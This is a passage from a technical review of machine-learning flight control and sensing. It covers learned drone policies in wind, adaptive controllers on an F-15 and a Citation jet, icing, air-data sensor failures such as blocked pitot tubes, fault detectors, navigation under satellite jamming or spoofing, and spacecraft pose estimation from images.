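because without a displacement nothing opposes the wind. Drag grows with the square of wind speed, so tripling the wind makes this displacement nine times as large. Ordinary autopilots usually add an integral term, which keeps increasing the correction for as long as an error persists. The baseline has no such term, so some of the 48 percent probably comes from removing a steady displacement that a standard autopilot would also have removed.

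Al Tasim and Sun then ran 90 pairs of flights in mean winds of 13 to 15 m/s, above the training maximum of 12. The average error was 1.30 metres with the policy and 5.19 metres without it. A few very bad flights account for much of the difference. The worst error was 47 metres without the policy and 3.8 metres with it. The policy evidently kept control somewhat beyond its training range, but the simulator capped the mean wind at 20 m/s, so the strongest conditions were milder than they should have been.

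Huang trained policies for a 0.83-kilogram racing drone in five kinds of air: still air, isolated gusts, von Kármán turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and a large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger swirls of air from the equations of fluid motion. Each policy then had to hover in all five. Position errors were between 0.29 and 0.33 metres in every combination, so the realism of the training wind made almost no difference. Comparisons between learned and conventional controllers can change completely when the conventional controller is better tuned.

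Huang tuned a geometric controller, a conventional design, once for this drone in still air. In wind, it never crashed and its errors were only 0.14 to 0.16 metres. A second conventional controller, with settings taken from a 27-gram drone, crashed in every windy test, about 0.2 seconds after take-off in the flights that Huang plotted. If Huang had used only this second controller as the baseline, the learned policies would have looked much better than conventional control.

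Huang reports that training on isolated gusts gave the lowest crash rate in every test, but the published figures don't quite support this. In the three most complex kinds of wind, policies trained on isolated gusts crashed in 2 percent of flights, while those trained with added vortices never crashed. Each test had only 50 flights, so 2 percent is a single crash, and the safer conclusion is that isolated gusts worked about as well as the more computationally demanding simulations. Even the policies trained in still air crashed in only 6 to 10 percent of flights. Their crash rate was 6 percent when they were tested in still air, so many of their crashes may have had little to do with wind.

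The racing drone's high power also helps explain the similar results. An 8 m/s wind accelerates it by about 0.5 m/s², but accelerates the 27-gram drone by about 8 m/s², close to the acceleration of gravity. Learned policies crashed the smaller drone in 36 to 58 percent of flights in 8 m/s turbulence, and more realistic training cannot make up for insufficient thrust.

*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026) studied broken control surfaces on aircraft flying in a steady wind and Dryden gusts. A plain policy received a description of the fault as an extra input. Another policy used a hypernetwork, a second network that receives the fault description and adjusts the main network's calculations. The main network can then behave quite differently when the rudder is jammed than when it works.

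The plain and hypernetwork policies both trained only on control surfaces stuck in one position. In the hardest test, the rudder jumped between positions for up to 10 seconds. The plain policy's worst error was 160 metres, while the best hypernetwork policies stayed within 30 metres. The hypernetwork method was sensitive to its settings, and one hypernetwork of intermediate size produced errors above 150 metres. Every policy received a correct description of the fault, which a real aircraft would have to measure or estimate. Marquis and Farhood did not vary the gusts to compare their effects, so the study provides better evidence about altered aircraft than about turbulence.

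### Neural-Fly in real wind

O'Connell and colleagues tested Neural-Fly on a real 2.6-kilogram quadrotor. They collected 12 minutes of training data, two minutes in each of six steady winds from still air to 6.1 m/s. During training, a second network was trained to identify the wind speed from the output of φ, and the training software penalised φ when the second network succeeded. This forced information about the particular wind into the coefficients a, leaving φ to describe aerodynamics common to all winds.

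The drone then flew a figure of eight, 2.5 metres wide, in front of a wall of 1,296 computer-controlled fans. The table gives the drone's average position error, in centimetres, with each controller. The first is a conventional controller with an integral term, and the next two are established adaptive methods that estimate the wind force directly, without a neural network.

| Wind (m/s) | Conventional | INDI | L1 | Neural-Fly |
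|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 6.9 |

These baselines are much stronger than the one in Al Tasim and Sun's study. The conventional controller's errors show that an integral term is not enough on a fast, curving path, because the required correction keeps changing. Neural-Fly did best in every wind, but its lead over INDI shrank from 35 percent at 8.5 m/s to 14 percent at 12.1 m/s, which is twice the strongest wind in its training data.

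O'Connell and colleagues also ran the same adaptation with a constant in place of φ. At 12.1 m/s this raised the error from 8.7 to 11.2 centimetres, so the network improved on adaptation alone. A network trained on data from a different, lighter drone gave an error of 9.4 centimetres, which suggests that much of what φ had learned did not depend on the exact vehicle.

The varying wind was far more regular than turbulence. It rose and fell smoothly every 6.28 seconds, the same time the drone took to fly a lap, so the drone met much the same wind at the same places on every lap. In the tunnel, cameras measured the drone's position to about a centimetre. Outdoors, with satellite navigation, the average error was 7.5 centimetres, but the wind reached only about 17 km/h, so all the strong-wind results come from the tunnel.

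### An F-15 and a business jet

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tried learning in flight on a much larger aircraft, a modified F-15 fighter. Bosworth, who worked on the programme, describes a four-channel digital control system with no mechanical or analogue backup, and an added computer for the neural network. The conventional part of the controller calculated the control commands that should make the F-15 respond like a reference model. The network adjusted these commands based on the remaining error, without identifying what caused it.

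In 2006, NASA's pilots flew with the network engaged while software simulated failures. In one test, the software froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll, so a pitch command produced only half the expected turning effect. In another, it abruptly made the aircraft less stable.

The network improved stability in the second test. But Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the system gave "little or no improvement" when a control surface failed. It was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's late corrections make each swing larger. Adaptation can add to the problem because the aircraft's response changes while the pilot is still adjusting to it. Drone experiments with no pilot on board cannot reveal this fault.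 NASA followed the flights with a revised adaptive system.

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) flew a Cessna Citation II business jet with a controller that began each test with no model of the aircraft, as they report in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*. CS-25 is the European certification standard for large aeroplanes. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the flights as the world's first demonstration of such a system on this class of aircraft.

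The jet's controller had to follow commanded pitch or roll rates, one axis at a time. For the first 20 to 25 seconds of a test, small preset control movements disturbed the jet while software fitted a linear model to its measured response. The controller then used this model to estimate a future penalty for tracking errors and control movements, and chose commands to reduce it. It uses a linear model and a quadratic penalty where many other reinforcement-learning controllers use neural networks, so the flights are evidence about learning in flight but not about neural networks.

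The team flew 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023 and marked five as failures. In two of these, the learned model had the wrong sign, so it predicted the opposite of the jet's real response. A controller using such a model can push the aircraft further from its target with every correction, like the wrong-way readings in the earlier landing example.

All five failures were among the first ten trials, in which the model stopped changing after the first phase. In the other 11 trials, the model updated continuously, and all succeeded. Continuous learning probably helped, but the team had also gained experience from the earlier flights, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

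Five of the successful trials compared the jet in its normal state with the landing gear down or the flaps extended. The controller still followed roll commands, with slight oscillation when the flaps were fully extended to 40 degrees. But the pilots changed the configuration and steadied the jet before each trial, and the controller then learned from scratch. The trials therefore show that it can learn to fly several configurations of the same aircraft, but not that it can cope with a sudden change while in control. The team did not set out to vary turbulence.

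Other designs for business jets do contain neural networks. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* describes a pitch controller for the larger Cessna Citation X. This controller also fits a model during flight, and a neural network corrects the model's remaining errors by adjusting its own weights.

### What ice does to a wing

Ice roughens a wing and distorts its leading edge. This disrupts the airflow over the top, which reduces lift and adds drag. The air also separates from the wing at a smaller angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. As the separation spreads, the wing stalls and lift drops sharply.

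A simple engineering model applies one correction to each aerodynamic coefficient:

C_iced = (1 + ηk) C

C is the coefficient's value for a clean aircraft, such as the lift gained per degree of angle of attack, the drag or the turning effect of the elevator. η is the severity of the icing and is zero for a clean aircraft. The constant k measures how sensitive that coefficient is to icing on that aircraft, and it is negative for quantities that ice reduces. In an invented example where η is 0.2 and k is −0.5 for lift per degree and 2.5 for drag, lift per degree falls by 10 percent and drag rises by half.

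The model is convenient for simulators because one number sets the severity of icing for the whole aircraft. But it cannot describe ice on only one wing, which makes the aircraft roll, and it is least reliable near a stall, where small changes in angle of attack have large effects.

The loss of maximum lift raises the stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can support the aircraft:

V_stall = √(2W / (ρ S C_max))

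where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C_max the maximum lift coefficient. If ice removes 30 percent of maximum lift, the stall speed increases by a factor of 1/√0.7, or about 20 percent. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots when clean then stalls at about 120. A pilot approaching at 130 knots has a margin of 10 knots instead of 30.

Turbulence uses up that margin because an upward gust increases the angle of attack, in radians, by roughly the gust speed divided by the airspeed. Suppose the clean wing has a maximum lift coefficient of 2.0, and the coefficient rises by 0.09 per degree of angle of attack. At 130 knots, an upward gust of about 11 m/s would stall the clean wing, but about 3 m/s would stall the iced one. A controller that copes with turbulence on a clean aircraft may therefore fail in the same turbulence when the wing is iced.

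### Flying with ice, and detecting it

None of the experiments above included real or simulated ice. Their results on faults and configuration changes are only partly relevant to icing, because a jammed rudder or an extended flap changes the aircraft at a known moment, whereas ice can build up unnoticed over many minutes.

Engineers could prepare a policy for ice by varying η during training, as they already vary the wind. They could also give a hypernetwork like Marquis and Farhood's an estimate of η in place of the fault description. Neither method helps much if the simulated iced aircraft behaves differently from a real one, and the model above is most likely to be inaccurate in this way near the stall.

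Adaptive controllers carry a different risk. As ice reduces lift, such a controller can hold the intended path by raising the nose. Each correction brings the wing closer to a stall, but the position error can stay small. A conventional autopilot can keep the pilot from noticing ice in the same way. Position error, the main measure in the drone studies, would therefore be a poor test of safety in ice. A better test would also measure how far the wing was from stalling.

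The Citation's method of learning from scratch would also be awkward here, because it begins by deliberately disturbing the aircraft. Switching to a simpler backup controller, a protection covered later, would help only if the backup's speed limits accounted for ice.

All these measures need an estimate of how much ice there is. A network can estimate η from the aircraft's behaviour over the previous seconds or minutes, using the elevator position, pitch rate, acceleration, airspeed and engine thrust. Simulated flights are convenient training data because the engineers set η themselves and so know its true value in every example.

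Ice is hard to identify because other conditions can have similar effects. If lift per degree falls by 10 percent, the wing needs an 11 percent larger angle to carry the same weight, for example 5.6 degrees instead of 5. An aircraft 11 percent heavier than its crew believed would need the same increase. An aircraft flying level at 70 m/s through air sinking at 0.7 m/s would also appear to need it, if it had no sensor for airflow direction and had to judge the angle from its pitch.

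The effects of gusts mostly cancel out over a minute or two while those of ice persist, so averaging over a longer period separates them but delays the warning. Drag helps distinguish ice from extra weight, since ice normally adds more drag than extra weight alone would cause. Both comparisons depend on a correct airspeed, and ice can also block the pitot tube that measures it.

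## What happens when air-data, inertial and satellite-navigation sensors fail?

When ice blocks a pitot tube, the airspeed reading is wrong but can look normal, and a neural network that takes it as input will process it as it would a correct reading. An error that grows slowly is often more harmful than an absurd value.

### Kinds of sensor fault

A short formula covers most imperfect readings:

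y(t) = x(t − τ) + b + rt + ε(t)

Here y is the reading at time t, x is the true quantity and ε is random noise that differs between readings. The constant b is a bias, r is the drift rate and τ is a delay. A stuck sensor instead repeats one value even when x changes, and during a dropout no value arrives.

| Fault | Example | Effect on a network that takes the signal as input |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Engine vibration in an accelerometer | The output jitters, but averaging removes much of the error |
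| Bias | An airflow vane mounted one degree off | The output is wrong in the same direction each time, and averaging doesn't help |
| Drift | A gyroscope warming up | The output gets gradually worse while every reading looks plausible |
| Stuck value | A frozen airflow vane | The output is about right until the true value changes |
| Dropout | A jammed satellite receiver | The output depends on what the software puts in place of the missing value |
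| Delay | An overloaded data link | The output suits an earlier moment, which matters most in fast manoeuvres |

Manufacturers don't always report a sensor's noise and bias separately. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) models a probe whose stated error in airflow angle is at most 1 degree. It represents this error as noise with a standard deviation of 0.33 degrees and adds a bias that the probe's documentation doesn't mention. Averaging 100 independent readings would reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.033 degrees but would not change the bias.

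The effect of replacing a missing sensor reading with 0 depends on whether software does so before or after rescaling the network's inputs. Engineers usually rescale by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the vertical load factor averaged 1 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the software inserts the 0 before rescaling, the network receives −10, far outside its training data. If it inserts the 0 after rescaling, the 0 represents a load factor of 1, the value for level flight, which is plausible but wrong in a steep turn.

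Range checks catch only obvious faults, such as an impossible latitude. *A Novel Online Data-Driven Algorithm for Detecting UAV Navigation Sensor Faults* calls a value a contextual fault if it would be valid on its own but is wrong given the other data. A blocked pitot tube can cause this kind of fault.

### The blocked pitot tube

A pitot tube faces forwards and collects the total pressure, pₜ. This is the static pressure of the surrounding air, pₛ, plus the dynamic pressure caused by the aircraft's motion. The airspeed indicator removes the static part, as the FAA's *Flight Instruments* explains. At moderate speeds the result is

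V = √(2(pₜ − pₛ)/ρ₀)

where ρ₀ is the standard air density at sea level, 1.225 kg/m³.

An aircraft is flying at 5,000 feet with an indicated speed of 100 m/s. In a standard atmosphere, the static pressure is about 84,300 pascals and the dynamic pressure about 6,100, for a total of 90,400. Ice then seals the pitot tube's inlet and drain hole, trapping air at that total pressure. If the aircraft climbs to 6,000 feet, the static pressure falls to 81,200 pascals. The difference between the trapped and static pressures grows to about 9,200 pascals, and the indicated speed rises to 123 m/s although the aircraft has not accelerated. If it descends to 4,000 feet instead, the indicated speed falls to 69 m/s. In level flight the reading stays at 100 m/s even if the aircraft slows towards a stall.

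If the inlet is blocked but the drain is open, the trapped air escapes and the airspeed reading quickly falls to zero, according to AOPA's *Training and Safety Tip*. Software can easily reject a reading of zero in cruise, but a reading of 123 m/s is harder to reject because it may be a normal speed for the same aircraft.

An autopilot or learned controller set to hold 100 m/s responds to the false increase by reducing thrust or raising the nose. Raising the nose makes the aircraft climb further, so the indicated speed rises again while the real speed drops.

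### Why three identical sensors may not help

Airliners carry several air-data sensors, and software compares their readings to reject one that disagrees. This works well if the sensors fail independently. If p is the chance that one sensor fails in an hour, the chance that at least two of three fail is about 3p². But if a fraction c of failures has a cause that disables all three, such as ice, the chance of losing them together is about cp. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and c is 5 percent. Independent failures then disable two or more sensors about 3 times in 100 million hours, while a common cause disables all three about 5 times in a million hours, or about 170 times as often. Adding a fourth identical sensor would hardly change the rate of common-cause failures.

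Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after a common-cause failure. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had conventional avionics without a neural network. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigation agency, ice crystals obstructed the pitot probes and made the measured speeds temporarily inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The crew's control inputs then destabilised the flight path. All 228 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The inconsistent speeds revealed a fault, but if several probes freeze in the same way, their readings can agree and pass a voting check.

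Redundancy can also fail when most of the sensors are working. In October 2008, one of three air-data units on Qantas 72, another A330 with no neural network involved, sent brief false spikes in angle of attack while the other two worked normally. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigation, traces the accident to the software that compared the units' readings. The flight computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If one of these deviated too far, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, but this method could not handle repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pushed the nose down, and at least 119 people were hurt. The investigators never established what triggered the spikes, and had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike on a chip.

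### Estimating airspeed without a pitot tube

A backup that works on a different principle is less likely to fail from the same cause. In steady flight, lift ties airspeed to quantities that other sensors can measure:

nW = ½ρV²S C_L

Here n is the load factor from an accelerometer, W the weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack and the control surfaces. Engineers who know the aircraft's aerodynamics well can calculate V from such equations. A network can instead learn the relation from flights on which the pitot tube worked.

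In *Robust Synthetic Air Data Estimation via Kalman-Aided Deep Learning Approach*, Bang, Lerro and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to estimate airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side). The aircraft was the Groppo G70, an ultralight with little room for spare sensors. The network's 11 inputs are roll and pitch angles, load factors and rotation rates for three axes, and the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. It reads 64 consecutive values of each input, so a single false spike stays among its inputs for 1.28 seconds.

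The team trained the network on about 69 minutes of real flight and tested it on three other flights by the same aircraft. Root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes, were 1.1 to 1.7 m/s for airspeed, 0.8 to 1.2 degrees for angle of attack and 1.2 to 2.0 degrees for sideslip. The network combines a convolutional design with a simpler one that follows slow trends. It had the lowest overall error of the six networks compared. However, the convolutional design alone estimated airspeed better on all three flights, so it may be the better choice for a pitot backup.

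Other estimators avoid some of these inputs. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) estimates airspeed from only the propeller's power and rotation rate. It contrasts this with an earlier network that also needs measured airflow angles. That network would be a poor backup if ice froze the airflow-angle vanes as well as the pitot tube. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, put vibration sensors inside a vehicle's skin, where ice cannot block them. In a wind tunnel, their network's average error was under 2.27 m/s, or 0.21 percent of the speed, and 0.44 degrees in angle of attack. The test data came from the middle of the same 16 runs that supplied the training data, so these figures don't show how well the method would work on a new flight.

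### When another input fails or the aircraft changes

Bang and colleagues pass the network's estimates through a Kalman filter that predicts how speed and airflow angles should change. If an estimate differs too much from the prediction, the filter discards it. They tested this by adding errors of ±2 to some estimates and delaying others by about 3 seconds. With the filter, the airspeed error fell 5 percent, from 1.20 to 1.14 m/s, and the angle-of-attack error fell 9 percent, from 0.90 to 0.82 degrees.

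These faults affected the network's outputs, whereas a failed gyroscope or accelerometer would affect its inputs. It would also affect the filter, which uses the same accelerations, rotation rates and attitude to make its predictions. A biased accelerometer could therefore push the network's estimate and the filter's prediction in the same direction, and the filter might accept the faulty estimate. This could easily be tested by adding a bias to one recorded input and rerunning the network and filter.

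Changes to the aircraft are harder to cover. The network has no input for weight. If it was trained on flights with only a pilot on board, at a total of 390 kilograms, and an 80-kilogram passenger joined the next flight, the aircraft would have to fly about 10 percent faster to stay level at the same angle of attack. At 25 m/s that is 2.5 m/s, more than the network's typical error. The inputs might reveal part of the change, but a network trained at one weight has no examples of it to learn from. Ice would also disturb the relation between angle of attack and airspeed, in the conditions where the pitot tube was most likely to fail. Bang and colleagues did not test high angles of attack or speeds above 30 m/s.

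Adding artificial errors to the training data can make a network less sensitive to them. Lerro and de Pasquale (2023) argue in *Assessment of global and local neural network's performance* that this requires careful tuning and extensive flight tests on each type of aircraft. They propose training data that is not specific to any aircraft, so that one network could serve many. *Design and Implementation of a High-Precision Wind-Estimation UAV with Onboard Sensors* (2025) also notes that learned wind estimators often transfer poorly to other sensors and vehicles.

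Some networks also depend on the sensor that is most likely to fail. *Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Wind Velocity Estimator for an Autonomous Robotic Airship* (2019) describes a network that uses pitot speed as an input to estimate the wind and a correction factor for the pitot tube. According to the paper, the network should respond quickly to sudden changes in wind but be very sensitive to measurement errors. If the tube were blocked, the network could indicate a change in wind that had not happened.

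### Learned fault detectors

A detector can compare each sensor's reading with an estimate based on the other sensors and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose the aircraft in the pitot example climbs at 1,000 feet per minute with its tube sealed. Its indicated speed initially rises by about 0.4 m/s every second, so a detector with a perfect estimate and a threshold of 5 m/s would raise the alarm after about 12 seconds. The detector would not raise an alarm in level flight at constant speed, because the trapped pressure still produces the correct speed reading.

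A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In Bang and colleagues' tests, 1 percent of the pooled speed and angle errors exceeded 3.7 m/s or 3.7 degrees. At 50 estimates per second, that averages one such error every two seconds, so a threshold of 3.7 would be useless unless the detector raised an alarm only when the gap lasted.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Imagefication*, trained a network to recognise air-data faults directly. Airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip and inertial measurements are arranged as a greyscale picture, which a standard image network can process. The inertial readings already contain the effects of the control forces, so the method needs no separate aerodynamic model for each aircraft. Using data from six combinations of aircraft and flight conditions, the team reached 98.7 percent accuracy. They also shrank the network by almost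 99 percent, without losing accuracy, so that it could run on a small onboard computer.

Even with 98.7 percent accuracy, the detector could raise frequent false alarms in continuous use. If it made one decision per second and misclassified 1.3 percent of healthy readings, it would raise about 47 an hour. Real faults are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove most isolated errors, but it would delay detection by another four seconds and miss brief spikes like those on Qantas 72. False alarms per flight hour and seconds to detection would be more useful measures than accuracy.

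Fault detectors also tend to be less accurate in real flight than in simulation. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues, 2026) reviews a two-stage drone detector by Sadhu and colleagues that correctly identified the type of fault or attack in 93 to 99 percent of simulated cases, but in 85 to 88 percent of cases on a real drone. Another drone-sensor detector in the review scored 99.6 percent, but only in simulation. The drop isn't inevitable, since Sarker and colleagues' own network identified damaged rotors with over 99 percent accuracy in real hexacopter flights. However, that network is designed to detect broken blades, and a biased gyroscope might produce a similar pattern.

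Closed-loop control makes it harder to tell which sensor is at fault. *UAV Sensor Fault Detection Using a Classifier without Negative Samples* added an offset, and separately a drift, to a simulated drone's roll-rate signal and plotted the effects on its roll angle, yaw angle and yaw rate. The controller acts on the false roll rate and changes the aircraft's actual motion, which the healthy sensors correctly measure.

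### Learned controllers with bad sensor data

Learned controllers can tolerate the ordinary flaws of working sensors. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) trained controllers on perfect simulated sensors, then added the noise and bias of a real Cessna Citation's sensors, along with vertical gusts of 15 feet per second. The simulated jet stayed stable. Its tracking errors were similar to those with perfect sensors, and its control movements were slightly noisier. This is encouraging for normal flight, but a blocked pitot tube or failed gyroscope produces much larger sensor errors.

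*ARMOR* (2025) tested a learned drone controller designed to withstand deliberate interference. The simulated tests included false satellite positions that drifted by 1 to 20 metres for up to a minute. A drift of 20 metres in a minute is a third of a metre per second, slow enough to pass a check for sudden jumps. A controller with no other source of position would follow the false signal and end up 20 metres off course.

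### Navigating by camera when satellite signals are jammed

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal and usually causes a dropout. Spoofing replaces it with a false signal, which can look like a slow drift. With no satellite signal, an aircraft can estimate its position from inertial sensors, but a constant accelerometer bias b causes a position error of roughly

e = ½bt²

With an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. The inertial units in airliners are much better, but their errors also grow with time.

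A camera can stop the position error from growing if it recognises something at a known position, such as a runway. Tracking the ground from frame to frame is less useful because the small errors in each step add up, so the position estimate still drifts. A vision network is a better backup than a second satellite receiver, at least in clear weather, because jamming does not affect a camera.

The camera-based landing systems described earlier may still depend indirectly on satellite navigation, because they must know which runway is in view to turn pixels into a position. An inertial error of 450 metres is larger than the distance between some parallel runways, so inertial navigation alone may not identify the right one. Daedalean's system had trouble with a parallel runway even without jamming.

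Spoofing can also cause the navigation filter to reject correct camera measurements. Suppose a false signal slowly moves the filter's position estimate 60 metres to one side, while the filter expects its estimate to differ from the camera's by about 10 metres. The camera's correct position is then six times the expected difference from the filter's estimate. A filter that rejects anything beyond three times the expected difference will discard the camera's measurement and keep following the false signal.

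## How do spacecraft vision networks cope with harsh light and ageing cameras?

A small spacecraft approaching a broken satellite may have only a camera to navigate by, whereas an airliner has other sources of position as well. The satellite may send no signals and carry no markers to guide the approach. Laser ranging would help, but the laser instrument from one satellite docking, MEV-1, has a mass of at least 12 kilograms and draws about 71 watts, according to *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026). Many researchers therefore try to estimate a satellite's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera) from a single image.

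### From one image to a pose

The most common method resembles the landing systems described earlier. Software crops the image around the target, and a network finds chosen points on it, such as corners and antenna tips. Tango, the small satellite in most of these tests, has 11 of these points. For each point, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of numbers that peaks where the point seems to be. A geometric routine like the one in the landing systems then calculates the pose from these points, so engineers must know the satellite's shape in advance.

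In orbit, inertial sensors measure only the visitor's own rotation, so the image must also reveal which way the target is facing. Researchers measure the rotation error as

e = 2 arccos |⟨q̃, q⟩|

where q̃ and q are the estimated and true orientations, each written as four numbers called a quaternion. The result is the angle through which the estimated satellite would have to turn to match the real one. Random guesses give an average error of about 126 degrees.

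Errors of about one pixel matter less for a nearby satellite than for a distant runway. With the camera described below, a body one metre wide spans about 300 pixels at 10 metres, so a one-pixel error in its width changes the estimated distance by only about 3 centimetres. Large errors usually occur when the network misplaces several points at once, for example by confusing the left and right sides of a nearly symmetrical satellite.

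### Light in orbit, and why training uses rendered pictures

Orbit has no air to scatter sunlight into the shadows. If the exposure makes a sunlit panel almost white, at level 250 of 256, a shaded surface that reflects a thousandth as much light will register as black. A longer exposure can reveal the shaded surface, but it turns the panel into a featureless white patch that may spread past the satellite's outline.

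Many satellites are wrapped in crinkled foil, which produces bright spots that jump about as the satellite turns. Sunlight reflected from the Earth softens the shadows on a satellite in some parts of its orbit and is absent in others. When the Earth is behind the satellite, cloud edges and coastlines can look like parts of it.

A network trained on real photographs would need thousands of them, each labelled with the exact pose. Close approaches between satellites are rare, and photographs of them mostly lack accurate labels. Researchers therefore train on rendered images, which come with exact labels. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, point out that real images from space are noisier and more harshly lit than rendered ones. Specialists call the resulting loss of accuracy the domain gap, a case of distribution shift.

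### SPEED+ and the 2021 challenge

Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) released *SPEED+*, a dataset for measuring this gap. It has 59,960 rendered pictures of Tango and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model in a laboratory at Stanford University. Two robot arms held the model and the camera at known positions, up to 10 metres apart. Glowing panels imitated soft light from the Earth in 6,740 of the photographs, called lightbox, and an arc lamp imitated direct sunlight in the other 2,791, called sunlamp.

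The SPEED+ laboratory images leave out some of the hardest conditions. The team took 3,000 sunlamp photographs and removed 209, either because glare hid the pose even from a person or because software could not separate the satellite model's glow from the robot arm's reflection. They also inserted pictures of the Earth behind some lightbox images but not behind sunlamp ones, so no test image combines direct glare with a bright Earth. The satellite model's blankets are matt black, so the dataset is a poor test of shiny foil. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) proposes adding an event camera, which records brightness changes at each pixel and can still pick up the satellite's structure in overexposed scenes.

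Even so, the first networks did badly. One called KRN had an average rotation error of 3.7 degrees on rendered images, 44.5 degrees on lightbox and 81 degrees on sunlamp. Its average position error on sunlamp was 14.6 metres, although the target was never more than about 10 metres away. When the team trained KRN on some of the laboratory images instead, its rotation error on the rest fell to about 6 degrees. The laboratory images evidently contained enough detail to find the pose, but a network trained on rendered images had not learned to use it.

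The European Space Agency (ESA) and Stanford then ran a public challenge from October 2021 to March 2022 (ESA, *Pose Estimation 2021*, 2021). In ESA's final lightbox table, 11 of the 36 teams had average rotation errors above 120 degrees, about as bad as guessing, though several of them entered only once or twice. The winning errors were 3.2 degrees on lightbox and 2.7 degrees on sunlamp.

Entrants received the laboratory images without the correct poses, and ESA acknowledged that mission developers would not normally have such images before launch. According to Park and D'Amico, both winners trained a second network to classify whether an output came from a rendered or a laboratory image, and trained the pose network to make the two hard to distinguish. The sunlamp winner also used its network's own estimates on the laboratory images as training labels.

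### The best laboratory results

Networks trained only on rendered pictures have since overtaken the winners. EagerNet did so in 2023, and Church and Nikolian report the lowest rotation errors they know of. They started from the 840-million-weight version of DINOv3, Meta's general-purpose vision network. They left its original weights unchanged and trained small added layers and a new section that outputs the heatmaps. Their best result combines three trained copies, each of which processes the image in four orientations.

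All the errors below are averages in degrees, measured on laboratory or rendered images. The research groups did not follow identical procedures, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Network | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp | Laboratory images in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRN, 2021 | 3.7 | 44.5 | 81.0 | None |
| Challenge winners, 2022 | – | 3.2 | 2.7 | Yes, without poses |
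| SPNv2 before adaptation, 2022 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 11.1 | None |
| EagerNet, 2023 | – | 1.8 | 2.7 | None |
| FastPose-ViT, 2025 | – | 12.3 | 18.3 | None |
| Church and Nikolian, 2026 | – | 1.2 | 1.6 | None |

*FastPose-ViT* (2025) describes a network for real-time use that outputs the pose directly, without the geometric routine. Its errors are larger, which is typical of that approach. However, using the routine does not guarantee accuracy. *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) lists errors of 11.4 and 17.0 degrees for UAKD, another recent method, which uses the routine.

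Church and Nikolian's larger network was clearly more accurate. With one copy and one pass per image, the version with 840 million weights had errors of 1.3 and 1.8 degrees, against 1.9 and 2.3 for the version with 303 million. But their network received images already cropped around the target's true position, whereas EagerNet had to find the target. They also chose some settings by looking at the test scores. This probably didn't lower the reported errors much, because when they chose settings on half of the images and tested on the other half, the errors were 1.2 and 1.5 degrees.

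A network with a low average error can still make a few dangerous mistakes. Church and Nikolian's best version was wrong by more than 30 degrees in about seven lightbox images (0.10 percent) and six sunlamp images (0.21 percent). In examples from their smaller networks, the failures occurred on frames that were nearly black or full of glare. Some versions also produced one impossible position at least 500 metres off, which would add 7 centimetres to the average over all lightbox images. A navigation filter could easily reject that position, but it might accept a mirrored orientation at a plausible distance, particularly if the same lighting produced the same mistake in many consecutive frames. Researchers cannot test this with SPEED+ because it contains separate images in random poses. A related dataset, SHIRT, has sequences, but only in soft light.

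The large network also needs a powerful computer. On a small Nvidia module from a family that flew in space in 2026, one pass took 134 milliseconds at 32 watts. All 12 passes would take about 1.5 seconds, which is fast enough for one reference mission that needs an update every two seconds. If the module ran at about 11 watts to save power, the 12 passes would take nearly 5 seconds. These were laboratory measurements without radiation, which can also flip bits in the processor.

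### Twenty-five photographs from orbit

The real Tango flew on the PRISMA mission, and researchers have labelled 25 photographs that its companion spacecraft took during an approach. Networks have processed these images only on the ground, long after the flight, so the results cover performance on real space images but not operation in orbit.

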